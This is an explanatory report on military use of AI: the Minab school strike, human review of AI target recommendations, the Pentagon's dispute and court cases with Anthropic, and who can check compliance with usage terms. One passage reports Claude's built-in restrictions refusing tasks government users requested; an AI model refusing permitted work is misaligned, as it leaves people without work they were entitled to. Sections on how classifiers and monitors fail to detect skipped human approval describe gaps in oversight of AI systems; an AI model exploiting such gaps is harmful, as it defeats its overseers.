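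If CNN's account is accurate, the software in the Minab case displayed a useful warning and people overrode it, so they did not simply trust the machine. That is closer to algorithm aversion than to automation bias, though haste may explain it better than distrust. The same people may have trusted the target's database entry too much. Requiring a person to approve every target would not have prevented either mistake.

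More review time on the day of the strike might not have helped either. The school was apparently on a list that staff had prepared before the war, and the reviewers needed recent information about the building. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common, but that imagery and initial intelligence are "just the start" of checking a target. He called the strike a failure of basic targeting doctrine. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) presents the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to meet the law-of-war requirement to take all feasible precautions.

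An official told CNN that investigators submitted their findings to US Central Command in April, and that the delay since then came from the need to examine failures going back years. In early July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Lawmakers demanded the findings later that month (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that officials intended to hold the report until after the midterm elections (cited in DeCamp, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, 2026). The elections were on November 3, and DoD had not released the findings by November 26.

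### Would people do better without the software?

People make terrible mistakes without AI, and more trust in a machine would have prevented one of them. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

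Whether software makes fewer mistakes than people depends on the task. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. These figures are more than two years old and may not reflect the current system's accuracy. Better object recognition would not necessarily have helped at Minab, because a program can correctly recognise a building even if its data doesn't show that children now go to school there.

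Better software could also reduce the total number of mistakes even if it made reviewers less careful. Suppose one program is wrong in 50 of 1,000 recommendations and an alert reviewer catches 40 of the errors. A better program is wrong in only ten, and a complacent reviewer catches five, so five wrong targets get through instead of ten. An armed force that cared only about the number of mistakes would choose the better program. But a reviewer who catches only half of the errors will be little help if the program is used in conditions that its developers did not test and its error rate jumps.

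Larry Lewis, who has advised the State Department and DoD on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties in his experience "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". An AI tool that copies the way staff already work can produce the same error faster. Lewis thinks tools could help prevent civilian harm, but says armed forces rarely ask for features that do this. One obvious feature would block a target whose intelligence is too old until someone has rechecked it. According to CNN's sources, staff had an alert for old intelligence before Minab, but officials could ignore it.

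### What would make an approval count as judgment?

A person can be in the loop and still be unable to intervene usefully. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) lists several reasons, including a poor understanding of the system, too many steps to monitor and automation bias. In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) wants operators to be attentive, deliberate and aware of the limits of their own judgment. He suggests that investigators could apply this standard after an attack goes wrong by asking whether the operator trusted the AI uncritically or dismissed it blindly.

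It is hard to prove what someone was thinking, so a force would need to rely on conditions it can check. A fixed minimum time per target would be crude, since 90 seconds may be ample for an incoming warhead but far too little for a building in a town. Wood and Rebera suggest treating judgment as a finite resource. An officer on the two-hundredth approval of the night may have plenty of time but little capacity left to judge the target. If judgment is limited in this way, a headquarters should also limit how many targets one officer approves in a shift and save the officer's attention for the doubtful ones.

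The officer also needs evidence that could show that the recommendation is wrong. For the school in Minab, this meant the date of the intelligence, any unresolved alerts and a recent image. A long explanation of how the software reached its score might have been less useful than the date alone. Kahn and colleagues note research suggesting that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

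Training probably helps, although the West Point experiment cannot show that it caused the difference between cadets and the public. A political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train users to reduce the risk of automation bias. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* concludes from the war that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. Wood and Rebera would broaden training to develop practical judgment, which they argue cannot be reduced to rules. A system may correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss a moral reason not to attack, and they argue that a person can recognize that reason only through practical judgment.

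But a well-trained officer has little room for judgment if superiors have ordered staff to skip the checks. Similarly, Kahn and colleagues would blame the organisation, rather than bias in the person who approved the target, for errors that result when procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. If CNN's sources are right about Minab, much of the responsibility lies with whoever put expediency first.

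Two officers who read the same outdated database entry will probably make the same mistake, however carefully they read it. For the check to be independent, the second officer needs a different source, or at least has to reach a view before seeing the first officer's conclusion. Holland Michel proposes an interface that prevents an operator from approving an autonomous attack until they have used other sources to check that no civilians are near the target. Another option, modeled on the West Point procedure, is to have the officer record an answer before the software shows its own. Both would slow approvals, which matters much more when the target is a mobile launcher than when it is a building that has been on a list for years.

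A headquarters could also measure how often its officers refuse recommendations. A refusal rate close to zero is a reason to look more closely, though it might only mean that the software is good. A higher rate proves little by itself. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and two officers each refuse 50, one might refuse exactly the wrong ones while the other refuses at random and catches, on average, two or three.

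To tell these officers apart, someone has to know which recommendations were wrong. In an exercise, trainers can plant known errors, as Kahn and colleagues did with their aircraft, and count both the errors that officers catch and the sound recommendations they reject. In a war, staff have to find out afterward what the strikes hit. Lewis considers this assessment more important than whether a human or a machine made the decision, because a force that does not assess the effects of its strikes cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

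## What happened when the Pentagon and Anthropic could not agree on terms?

DoD and Anthropic both said they wanted people involved in the use of force, but they disagreed about who would set and interpret that limit. In March 2026 DoD labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued in two courts. The courts have since issued opposite rulings on two versions of the label, and neither has decided what Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons means.

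### From the first contracts to the deadline

The two restrictions that DoD rejected in 2026 had applied to its use of Claude for about two years. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, DoD didn't treat them as a security risk during that time. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and DoD's chief AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement in July 2025. By January 2026 the usage policy for DoD work permitted even offensive cyber operations.

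The disagreement began in the autumn of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a DoD platform. DoD told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make the model available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept two. Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from early December until early March.

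Hegseth made the demand general policy in his AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026. He ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to every DoD contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. The order appears under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

Six days before the memo, American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, reportedly with help from Claude. The two sides dispute what Anthropic asked about the raid. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) relays Michael's account that an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael wrote that this made DoD wonder whether the company might "cause their software to stop working". The court record includes press reports, submitted by Anthropic, that name Palantir as the contractor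 and describe Anthropic as raising concerns about Claude's role. Anthropic suggested that DoD had misunderstood the exchange.

The California court could not tell from DoD's evidence whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use. Before DoD imposed the label, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to the use.

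The Congressional Research Service, relying on press reports, says DoD asked AI companies to allow their systems to be used for all lawful purposes because of the inquiry. But according to the court record, DoD had already made this demand of Anthropic the previous autumn, before the raid, so the inquiry may have hardened DoD's position but could not have prompted the demand.

Amodei met Hegseth on February 24. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said DoD had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over the department. The government did not dispute her account. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses, although his memo had given officials until July to change the contracts.

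Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from other agencies as well. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

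Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 the next afternoon, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and gave departments such as DoD six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that nobody who did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with DoD.

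### What each side wanted

DoD said it did not want weapons without human involvement. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, it also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose Anthropic wanted to exclude. It objected to letting a supplier decide on those uses. A commander needs to know before an operation that a tool will do what the force asks of it, and a limit that someone outside the chain of command interprets makes that less certain. Hegseth also argued that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should direct the armed forces.

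DoD's worry about refusals had some basis. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. However, one known case is weak evidence about the military because it involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, not the version for national security customers.

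Anthropic's best reply was that it was setting a condition of sale on a model it thought too unreliable for autonomous weapons. Amodei repeatedly offered to help DoD move to another supplier, so Anthropic did not have a veto over DoD, at least in the long run. In the short run DoD had less choice because, by Anthropic's own account, Claude was reportedly the frontier model DoD used most, and replacing it would take months.

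DoD's agreement with OpenAI makes its objection to Anthropic's terms clearer. In that agreement, DoD accepted a clause on autonomous weapons that defers to the government's own rules. Amodei reportedly called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a message to staff that The Information published.

The two sides could also mean different things by human involvement. DoD could consider a commander's decision to launch enough, while Anthropic wanted a person to take part in each attack. DoD could therefore sincerely want people involved and still want some weapons that choose their own targets. A shared definition might have narrowed this gap, but someone would still have had to apply it to weapons that neither side had foreseen.

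### The supply-chain-risk label

DoD used two laws against Anthropic. The older, Section 3252, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. Congress passed it out of concern that a globalised technology industry had left DoD open to attacks on its networks. The law covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. DoD's 2012 instructions gave foreign intelligence services and terrorists as examples of such adversaries. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls the designation of Anthropic unprecedented.

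The newer law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its broader definition covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function.

Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. The reasons came from a four-page memo in which Michael described a risk that grew during the negotiations. He wrote that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law and had then asked for an "approval role in the operational decision chain". He also wrote that the company had become hostile in the press and had questioned the use of its technology during active operations. He described that use as "clearly permitted" by Anthropic's terms with the contractor.

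On March 4, the day the notice arrived, Michael also emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The California court found it difficult to reconcile that email with a memo from two days earlier that called the company an unacceptable threat. DoD's chief information officer soon ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

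### How the courts ruled

Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. It needed two because a company excluded under the 2018 Act can take its challenge straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, as *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains. Anthropic's other claims went to Judge Rita Lin in the Northern District of California.

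| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | The orders that Trump and Hegseth posted, and the Section 3252 designation | The exclusion under the 2018 Act |
| First ruling | March 26: suspended all three | April 8: refused to suspend the exclusion |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for DoD, by two votes to one |
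| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | Not under Section 3252 | Yes, under the 2018 Act |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against public criticism | DoD acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |

In an April order, the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how DoD obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The California injunction concerned a separate designation and stayed in force. The Congressional Research Service mistakenly wrote that the April order undid it.

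By the summer the government had largely abandoned its most alarming claim, that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down a model once DoD has installed it. The company has to train a replacement, which DoD and the cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it distrusted the company, and Lin traced that distrust mainly to Anthropic's public criticism. She also thought a blanket ban on business with defence contractors went far beyond any plausible security need.

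The D.C. Circuit was more concerned about future versions of Claude. Anthropic shapes each version through training, and the majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) wrote that DoD "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant, because the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

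This reasoning could apply to almost any developer. At the hearing in May, Judge Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Judge Katsas described the model as "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions also fit the models that replaced Claude. The difference was that Anthropic refused to accept DoD's terms.

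Judge Henderson, who dissented, read "manipulate" alongside the other verbs in the 2018 Act, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deliberate and deceptive subversion. In her view, the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in Section 3252, so the rulings on the two statutes are compatible. The findings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Lin was also ruling on the two social media posts, which attacked the company's politics and are much stronger evidence of retaliation than the exclusion alone. But Michael's memo supports both courts' findings, since he gave the contract terms and the hostile publicity as separate reasons why the risk had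 grown.

### Did either court interpret the limit on weapons?

Neither court decided, or needed to decide, what "lethal autonomous warfare" covers or whether any use of Claude would have broken the limit. Anthropic did not sue DoD for breaking the contract, and DoD did not claim in court that Anthropic had broken it. The claims concerned free speech, fair procedure and the government's powers under the two statutes. The judges also did not have to consider whether a particular weapon allowed "appropriate levels of human judgment" under the directive.

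Lin examined Michael's claim that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in operations. In a later declaration, Michael traced the claim to a meeting on December 4 and the disputed remark about calling Anthropic for exceptions. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operational decisions beyond the usage policy. Her finding covers only what Anthropic asked for, so it does not settle whether a supervised missile defence, or a swarm hunting for scattered tanks, would have needed an exception.

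The one real operation in the record didn't test the weapons limit either. According to Stanciuc, the D.C. Circuit's opinion mentions a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an operation overseas. By March, however, Michael was saying that the use he had complained about was permitted, and Amodei had said that Anthropic did not object to it. They still disagreed about whether a supplier should ask questions about an operation at all.

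The D.C. Circuit's ruling nevertheless weakens limits like Anthropic's. DoD could always turn down a supplier whose terms it disliked, but now it can also treat that supplier as a security risk under the 2018 Act and keep its product out of contractors' work for the department. A company that wants to restrict how DoD uses its model therefore has more to lose than one contract, however clearly it words the restriction.

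### Where relations stand

DoD has cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. In September it was close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Lin's August ruling permanently blocked the wider penalties but left DoD free to choose another provider (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). The exclusion under the 2018 Act remains in force.

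No waiver that lets a military unit keep using Claude seems to have become public. The break has not been complete, though. In April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. Lin's ruling cites news reports from around that time that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. The agency is part of DoD, and the rest of the department was under orders to remove Anthropic's products. It is unclear how the reported deployment fitted with that exclusion.

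Both cases could continue for years. The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. At both sides' request, that court paused the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the September ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive.

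In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not much to base a forecast on. The petition was still pending in mid-November. Even a win for Anthropic would only remove the label, and would not require DoD to buy Claude again or accept the limit on weapons.

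## Who decides whether a particular use complied?

No single body decides whether a particular use complied. A company can judge whether a customer broke its contract, and DoD judges whether its own people followed Directive 3000.09, but a court would rarely reach a ruling on either. DoD holds most of the evidence and is also the party under suspicion. The litigation over Anthropic's supply-chain label did not address any of these questions.

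Suppose DoD has fielded a targeting system as a semi-autonomous weapon, so an officer must select every target. A commercial model ranks suspected missile launchers, the officer approves some of them, and the system sends orders to automatic missile batteries. One night, the system sends four orders within three seconds of the model producing its list. The duty officer says she approved them. A technician thinks someone had switched on a setting that automatically approves high-scoring targets.

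If the technician is right, the headquarters broke the directive by using the weapon as an autonomous one without senior review. It would also have broken any contract term like Anthropic's, and probably one like OpenAI's, because DoD policy required an operator to control the selection of targets. If nobody had verified the targets, the attack may have broken the law of war as well. Different people would judge each breach.

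| Possible judge | What it can see | What it can decide | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Its own logs, if it runs the model; otherwise little | Whether it believes the customer broke the contract | Suspension or termination, if the contract and the technology allow it |
| Commanders and military lawyers | Orders, system records and the people involved | Whether the unit broke its orders or the law of war | Discipline, or a halt to using the system |
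| The directive's reviewers | Test results and what military departments report | Whether to approve the weapon | Refusal of approval |
| DoD's inspector general | Most DoD records, unless the Secretary blocks the inquiry | Findings and recommendations | Nothing directly |
| Contract boards and courts | Evidence from the parties, within the limits of secrecy | What the contract means and who owes what | Mostly payment |
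| Congress and its auditors | What DoD and its contractors hand over | Whether DoD follows law and policy | Subpoenas, funding and new laws |

### What can the company see?

OpenAI claims more ability to check compliance than its competitors do. Because it runs its models in the cloud, OpenAI says it can "independently verify" that DoD does not cross its red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. OpenAI could train one to flag conversations in which a user seems to ask the model to control a weapon.

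In the example, the classifier would have little to flag. The model received sensor reports and returned a ranked list, just as it had the night before, when the officer approved each target. The setting that removed her from the process was in other software. Transformer relays this objection from The Verge, whose source knew about the companies' negotiations with the Pentagon. The source said classifiers "wouldn't be able to confirm whether a human reviewed" a decision to attack.

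The objection is right about this strike, but a classifier could catch some others. If the model were an agent that sent the firing orders itself, OpenAI's logs would contain the orders and might show that the agent never waited for a reply. DoD could also send approval records to OpenAI for checking. Those records would prove that someone clicked a button, but not that they looked at the target first.

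The Verge's source also said that OpenAI's classifiers could not block an action the government had determined to be legal. The published contract language doesn't settle whether this is true. OpenAI claims full discretion over its safety software, but it has agreed to let DoD use its technology for all lawful purposes. Transformer reports that Altman told staff they "do not get to make operational decisions" about the Pentagon's use of the technology, so OpenAI seems unlikely to stop a strike that DoD considers lawful.

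OpenAI also promises to have engineers and safety researchers with security clearances "in the loop". An engineer working at the headquarters might know about the automatic setting, which no classifier could detect. But a clearance does not entitle its holder to follow every operation. An engineer who learned something classified could share it only with cleared people who needed to know it, and these might not include the executives who would decide whether to end the contract.

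Anthropic could see much less on the classified systems that ran Claude. In June 2026, more than three months after the Minab strike, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the attack, according to The Next Web. He could not have judged whether Claude's use complied without knowing whether it had been used.

A developer sees even less of how its model is used when an integrator supplies it. According to Palantir's general documentation, Anthropic cannot see users' prompts. Even if it could, it would not see the officer's approval, which happens in Palantir's product after the model has answered. The record of that approval would belong to DoD or Palantir, and on a classified network neither could simply send it to a developer who asked for it.

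The developer can ask the integrator what happened, but asking has risks. DoD cited Anthropic's reported questions about the Maduro raid among its reasons for calling the company a security risk. Palantir, the integrator, also has little reason to report a suspected breach to a supplier because it depends on DoD for business.

### What can the company do about a breach?

A developer that believes DoD broke the contract can complain, refuse to renew, or try to stop the service. OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement over a violation, though it does not expect one. Because OpenAI runs the model, it would presumably have the technical means to cut off access. Once DoD had installed Claude, Anthropic could not cut off access and could only withhold later versions. Google's contract reportedly denies it a veto over operational decisions.

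Termination is also a crude response to four strikes. It would take the model away from every other office that used it, including those that had followed the rules, and DoD could move the targeting work to another company's model. A developer would need to be fairly sure of its facts before terminating, and most of those facts would have to come from DoD, the customer it was accusing.

### How does DoD judge its own people?

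The unit's commander could find out what happened more easily than anyone else. An investigating officer could question the duty officer, check who had changed the setting, and compare the time of her approval with the time of the orders. DoD policy requires units to report credible information about possible law-of-war violations up the chain of command. Military lawyers would advise on whether these strikes qualified, and the commander could discipline people or stop using the system.

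But law-of-war investigators can clear a strike that broke the contract. If all four vehicles were launchers and no civilians were near, they might reasonably find no unlawful attack, even though no human had selected the targets. They would have no particular reason to read OpenAI's or Google's terms. The contracting officer, who manages the agreement for DoD, would have a reason to read them but might never hear about the strikes.

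Senior officials review weapons under Directive 3000.09, but they do not judge individual attacks. If the headquarters had turned a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one, the officials could insist on a review before anyone used it that way again. They would depend on the military to report the change, and they do not normally publish their decisions.

DoD's inspector general is more independent of the people who ran the operation. The office can demand documents, interview staff and refer suspected crimes to prosecutors, but it can only recommend that DoD change a practice or discipline someone. By law, the Secretary of Defense can block an inquiry that involves sensitive operational plans or intelligence, though Congress must be told. President Trump dismissed the previous inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen at other agencies, so a successor has reason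 to be careful.

### What did auditors find about DoD's oversight of AI?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of DoD's safeguards, on October 14, 2026. It examines "Responsible AI", DoD's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. A 2021 memo set out six tenets for this approach, including oversight, testing and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets were ultimately a memo, not a department instruction.

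GAO surveyed officials from ten parts of DoD about one AI project each; the projects included automatic target recognition and agents. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said the requirements for their projects were not "aligned with Responsible AI tenets". Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Six had identified risks in using their projects in operations.

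The four projects labeled "not aligned" may not have broken the tenets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that officials for those projects said none of their requirements matched the tenets. A project might have good monitoring without a written requirement for it, but if the monitoring were poor, the lack of a requirement would make it harder to hold anyone responsible.

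Seven of the ten officials expected continuous monitoring, and nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies or begun to. GAO warned that ten projects cannot represent all of DoD, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and probably had more. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before Hegseth's AI strategy made speed the priority, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

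The staffing figures are firmer because they do not depend on a sample. The division that runs Responsible AI had authority to fill ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist, and had filled three by February 2026. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) adds that the council coordinating the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because its members were busy with a toolkit for generative AI. The council still has no charter.

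Bot Mutiny describes a Marine Corps survey response saying that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and an Air Force response complaining that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. So when the military uses a commercial model in classified work, neither side has a full view of that use, because the developer cannot see the operation and the military cannot see much of the model.

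The division belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which reported to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025, when DoD moved it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael. Michael also reviews autonomous weapons before development and led the negotiations with Anthropic. According to GAO, the January strategy "clarified" that Responsible AI means using models free from usage-policy limits on lawful military work. An office with that mandate is unlikely to look for breaches of a company's terms.

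GAO recommended that DoD give the council a charter and address the staffing problem. DoD agreed to both, but a GAO representative told NPR that DoD had not made either change by October 22.

DoD has also cut the office that independently tests weapons under realistic conditions. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, projecting savings of $300 million a year. By February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast-track acquisition route. Its staff warned that the armed services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests.

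### What should an investigator compare the strike with?

To decide whether the four strikes complied, an investigator needs to know what the officer was supposed to do. Ideally, the programme's documents would specify what she had to see before approving a target and who could change the approval settings, but DoD's rules for buying software do not ensure that they do.

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines the Software Acquisition Pathway, DoD's main process for buying software. During planning, a programme must write strategies for acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and product support, among other documents. The pathway requires no separate document on human oversight. Guidance on oversight is spread across supplemental material such as the Responsible AI toolkit.

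Lugo and Davis reached this result by applying the planning rules to two invented programmes. One combined images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The other used conventional software to plan fuel-efficient flights. At each stage they asked whether the rules gave a programme team explicit, partial or no guidance on matters such as data, testing and human oversight. The comparison helped them separate problems specific to AI from gaps that affect all software.

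Lugo and Davis found that the pathway leaves programme offices to interpret the AI-specific rules locally and inconsistently. This was an exercise on paper, so it does not prove that real targeting programmes have poor oversight plans. A good programme manager can write an oversight plan without being told to. But two offices could buy the same model and write down different duties for the officer, or none. An investigator would then have to judge her by whatever her unit had written. Lugo and Davis recommend a branch of the pathway designed for AI.

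### Can a contract board or a court decide?

Under the Contract Disputes Act of 1978, a company with a claim about a federal procurement contract first submits it to the contracting officer, who works for the government. If the officer rejects it, the company can appeal to the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. A company can ask for an interpretation of the contract instead of money, so the board could in principle decide what "independently direct autonomous weapons" means.

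That would be the most direct way to get an outside ruling on one of these clauses, but the companies that would want a ruling may not be able to use it. DoD announced OpenAI's first award, in 2025, as an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible arrangement for prototypes that is not a procurement contract. The Act generally does not cover these agreements. If the 2026 agreement is the same kind, its unpublished terms on disputes would matter more.

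A developer that supplies its model through an integrator such as Palantir is a subcontractor, and a subcontractor normally cannot bring a claim against the government by itself. The integrator would have to bring the claim on the developer's behalf, against its own customer.

A claim for damages would not help the developer much. If DoD had paid its bills, the developer would struggle to show that a headquarters cost it money by skipping an approval. Boards and courts can award compensation, but they do not usually order the military to stop using a product. The standard disputes clause in federal contracts also requires a company to keep working while a dispute arising under the contract is pending.

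DoD can also end the contract even if the board would side with the company about its clause. Federal contracts normally let the government terminate "for convenience", which means without accusing the company of anything. The government pays for completed work and reasonable closing costs but not for the profits the company expected. To overturn the termination, a company generally has to prove bad faith or an abuse of discretion, and few companies succeed.

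Secrecy can prevent a court from deciding a case. In 1991 the Navy cancelled the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft, and accused its makers of default. They replied that the government had withheld what it knew about stealth technology. In General Dynamics v. United States (2011), the Supreme Court held that if state secrets prevent a court from judging a plausible defence, the court should leave both sides where they were when they went to court. Neither side could collect the more than $1 billion it wanted from the other. A dispute over the four strikes might end the same way if the only proof of who approved them was classified, although some judges can hear classified evidence.

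People outside the contract have even less chance. A campaign group would have to show that the breach had concretely injured it, and strong disapproval of autonomous weapons does not count. The family of someone killed in a strike has a concrete injury but is not a party to the contract. American courts have also been unwilling to second-guess military targeting. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit dismissed a suit brought for the families of two men killed by a drone strike in Yemen, because it considered the decision to strike a matter for the political branches.

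### What can Congress find out?

DoD notifies Congress when it waives the directive's senior review, and must send Congress an annual report on approvals of lethal autonomous weapons. The notices and the report would not necessarily reveal the four strikes in the example, because the headquarters officially had a semi-autonomous weapon and so nobody asked for a waiver or an approval.

Committees can also demand documents and call witnesses. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have made Pentagon contracts one of their main targets. However, an executive order of November 20, 2026 makes it harder for committees to get information from contractors. ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026) reports that contractors and subcontractors must consult the administration about congressional inquiries and withhold communications that the White House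 considers privileged. Companies that fail to comply could lose their contracts and future government work.

The White House argues that members of Congress have harassed private companies to get at confidential executive discussions. Presidents of both parties have claimed a privilege to keep such discussions confidential. But courts can reject such claims, and contractors will have to act before any court has ruled. Tillipman (2026), in *Trump’s new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress’ oversight authority*, says they must choose between an immediate threat to their business and contempt proceedings later. A developer that suspected a breach would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

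GAO can still examine DoD for Congress, but its leadership is about to change. Trump has nominated Eric Ueland, the deputy director of the White House budget office, to lead GAO for a 15-year term. According to Government Executive, Ueland has promised to oversee the administration he helped run.

### How does NSPM-11 change the balance?

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed a memorandum that weakens the companies' already limited means of enforcing their terms. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) applies to DoD, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum and orders an update of Directive 3000.09.

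Section 2(c) requires them to ensure, through contracts "or other means", that no company or adversary can "prevent use of" an AI system that personnel rely on, weaken it, shut it down, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum's grammar leaves unclear whether approval would excuse all of these actions or only modification. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) uses the more permissive reading, under which a company could disable a system if the government agreed beforehand.

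The section covers what a company is able to do, so a company could breach it without ever switching anything off. This changes little for a model like Claude, installed on systems its developer cannot reach, but it is a much bigger problem for OpenAI, whose agreement relies on a cloud service and safety software it controls. A classifier that refuses a request prevents a use of the model, and an update to that classifier might count as a material modification. OpenAI's right to terminate could also conflict with the rule if a headquarters depended on the model. The agreement predates the memorandum by three months, and it is unclear whether the two sides have since changed it.

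Section 3(b) adds a penalty by requiring agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. This covers subcontractors too, so a developer cannot avoid it by selling through Palantir. An agency can terminate for convenience, or for default if it claims the company failed to perform. A company that has kept to its contract should have a good case if it contests a default termination, but it would have far less to argue about if DoD chose convenience.

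The memorandum does not define "pattern" or give the company a hearing before the agency head decides. It also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. A company could still rely on rights under other laws, as Anthropic did when it sued over its label.

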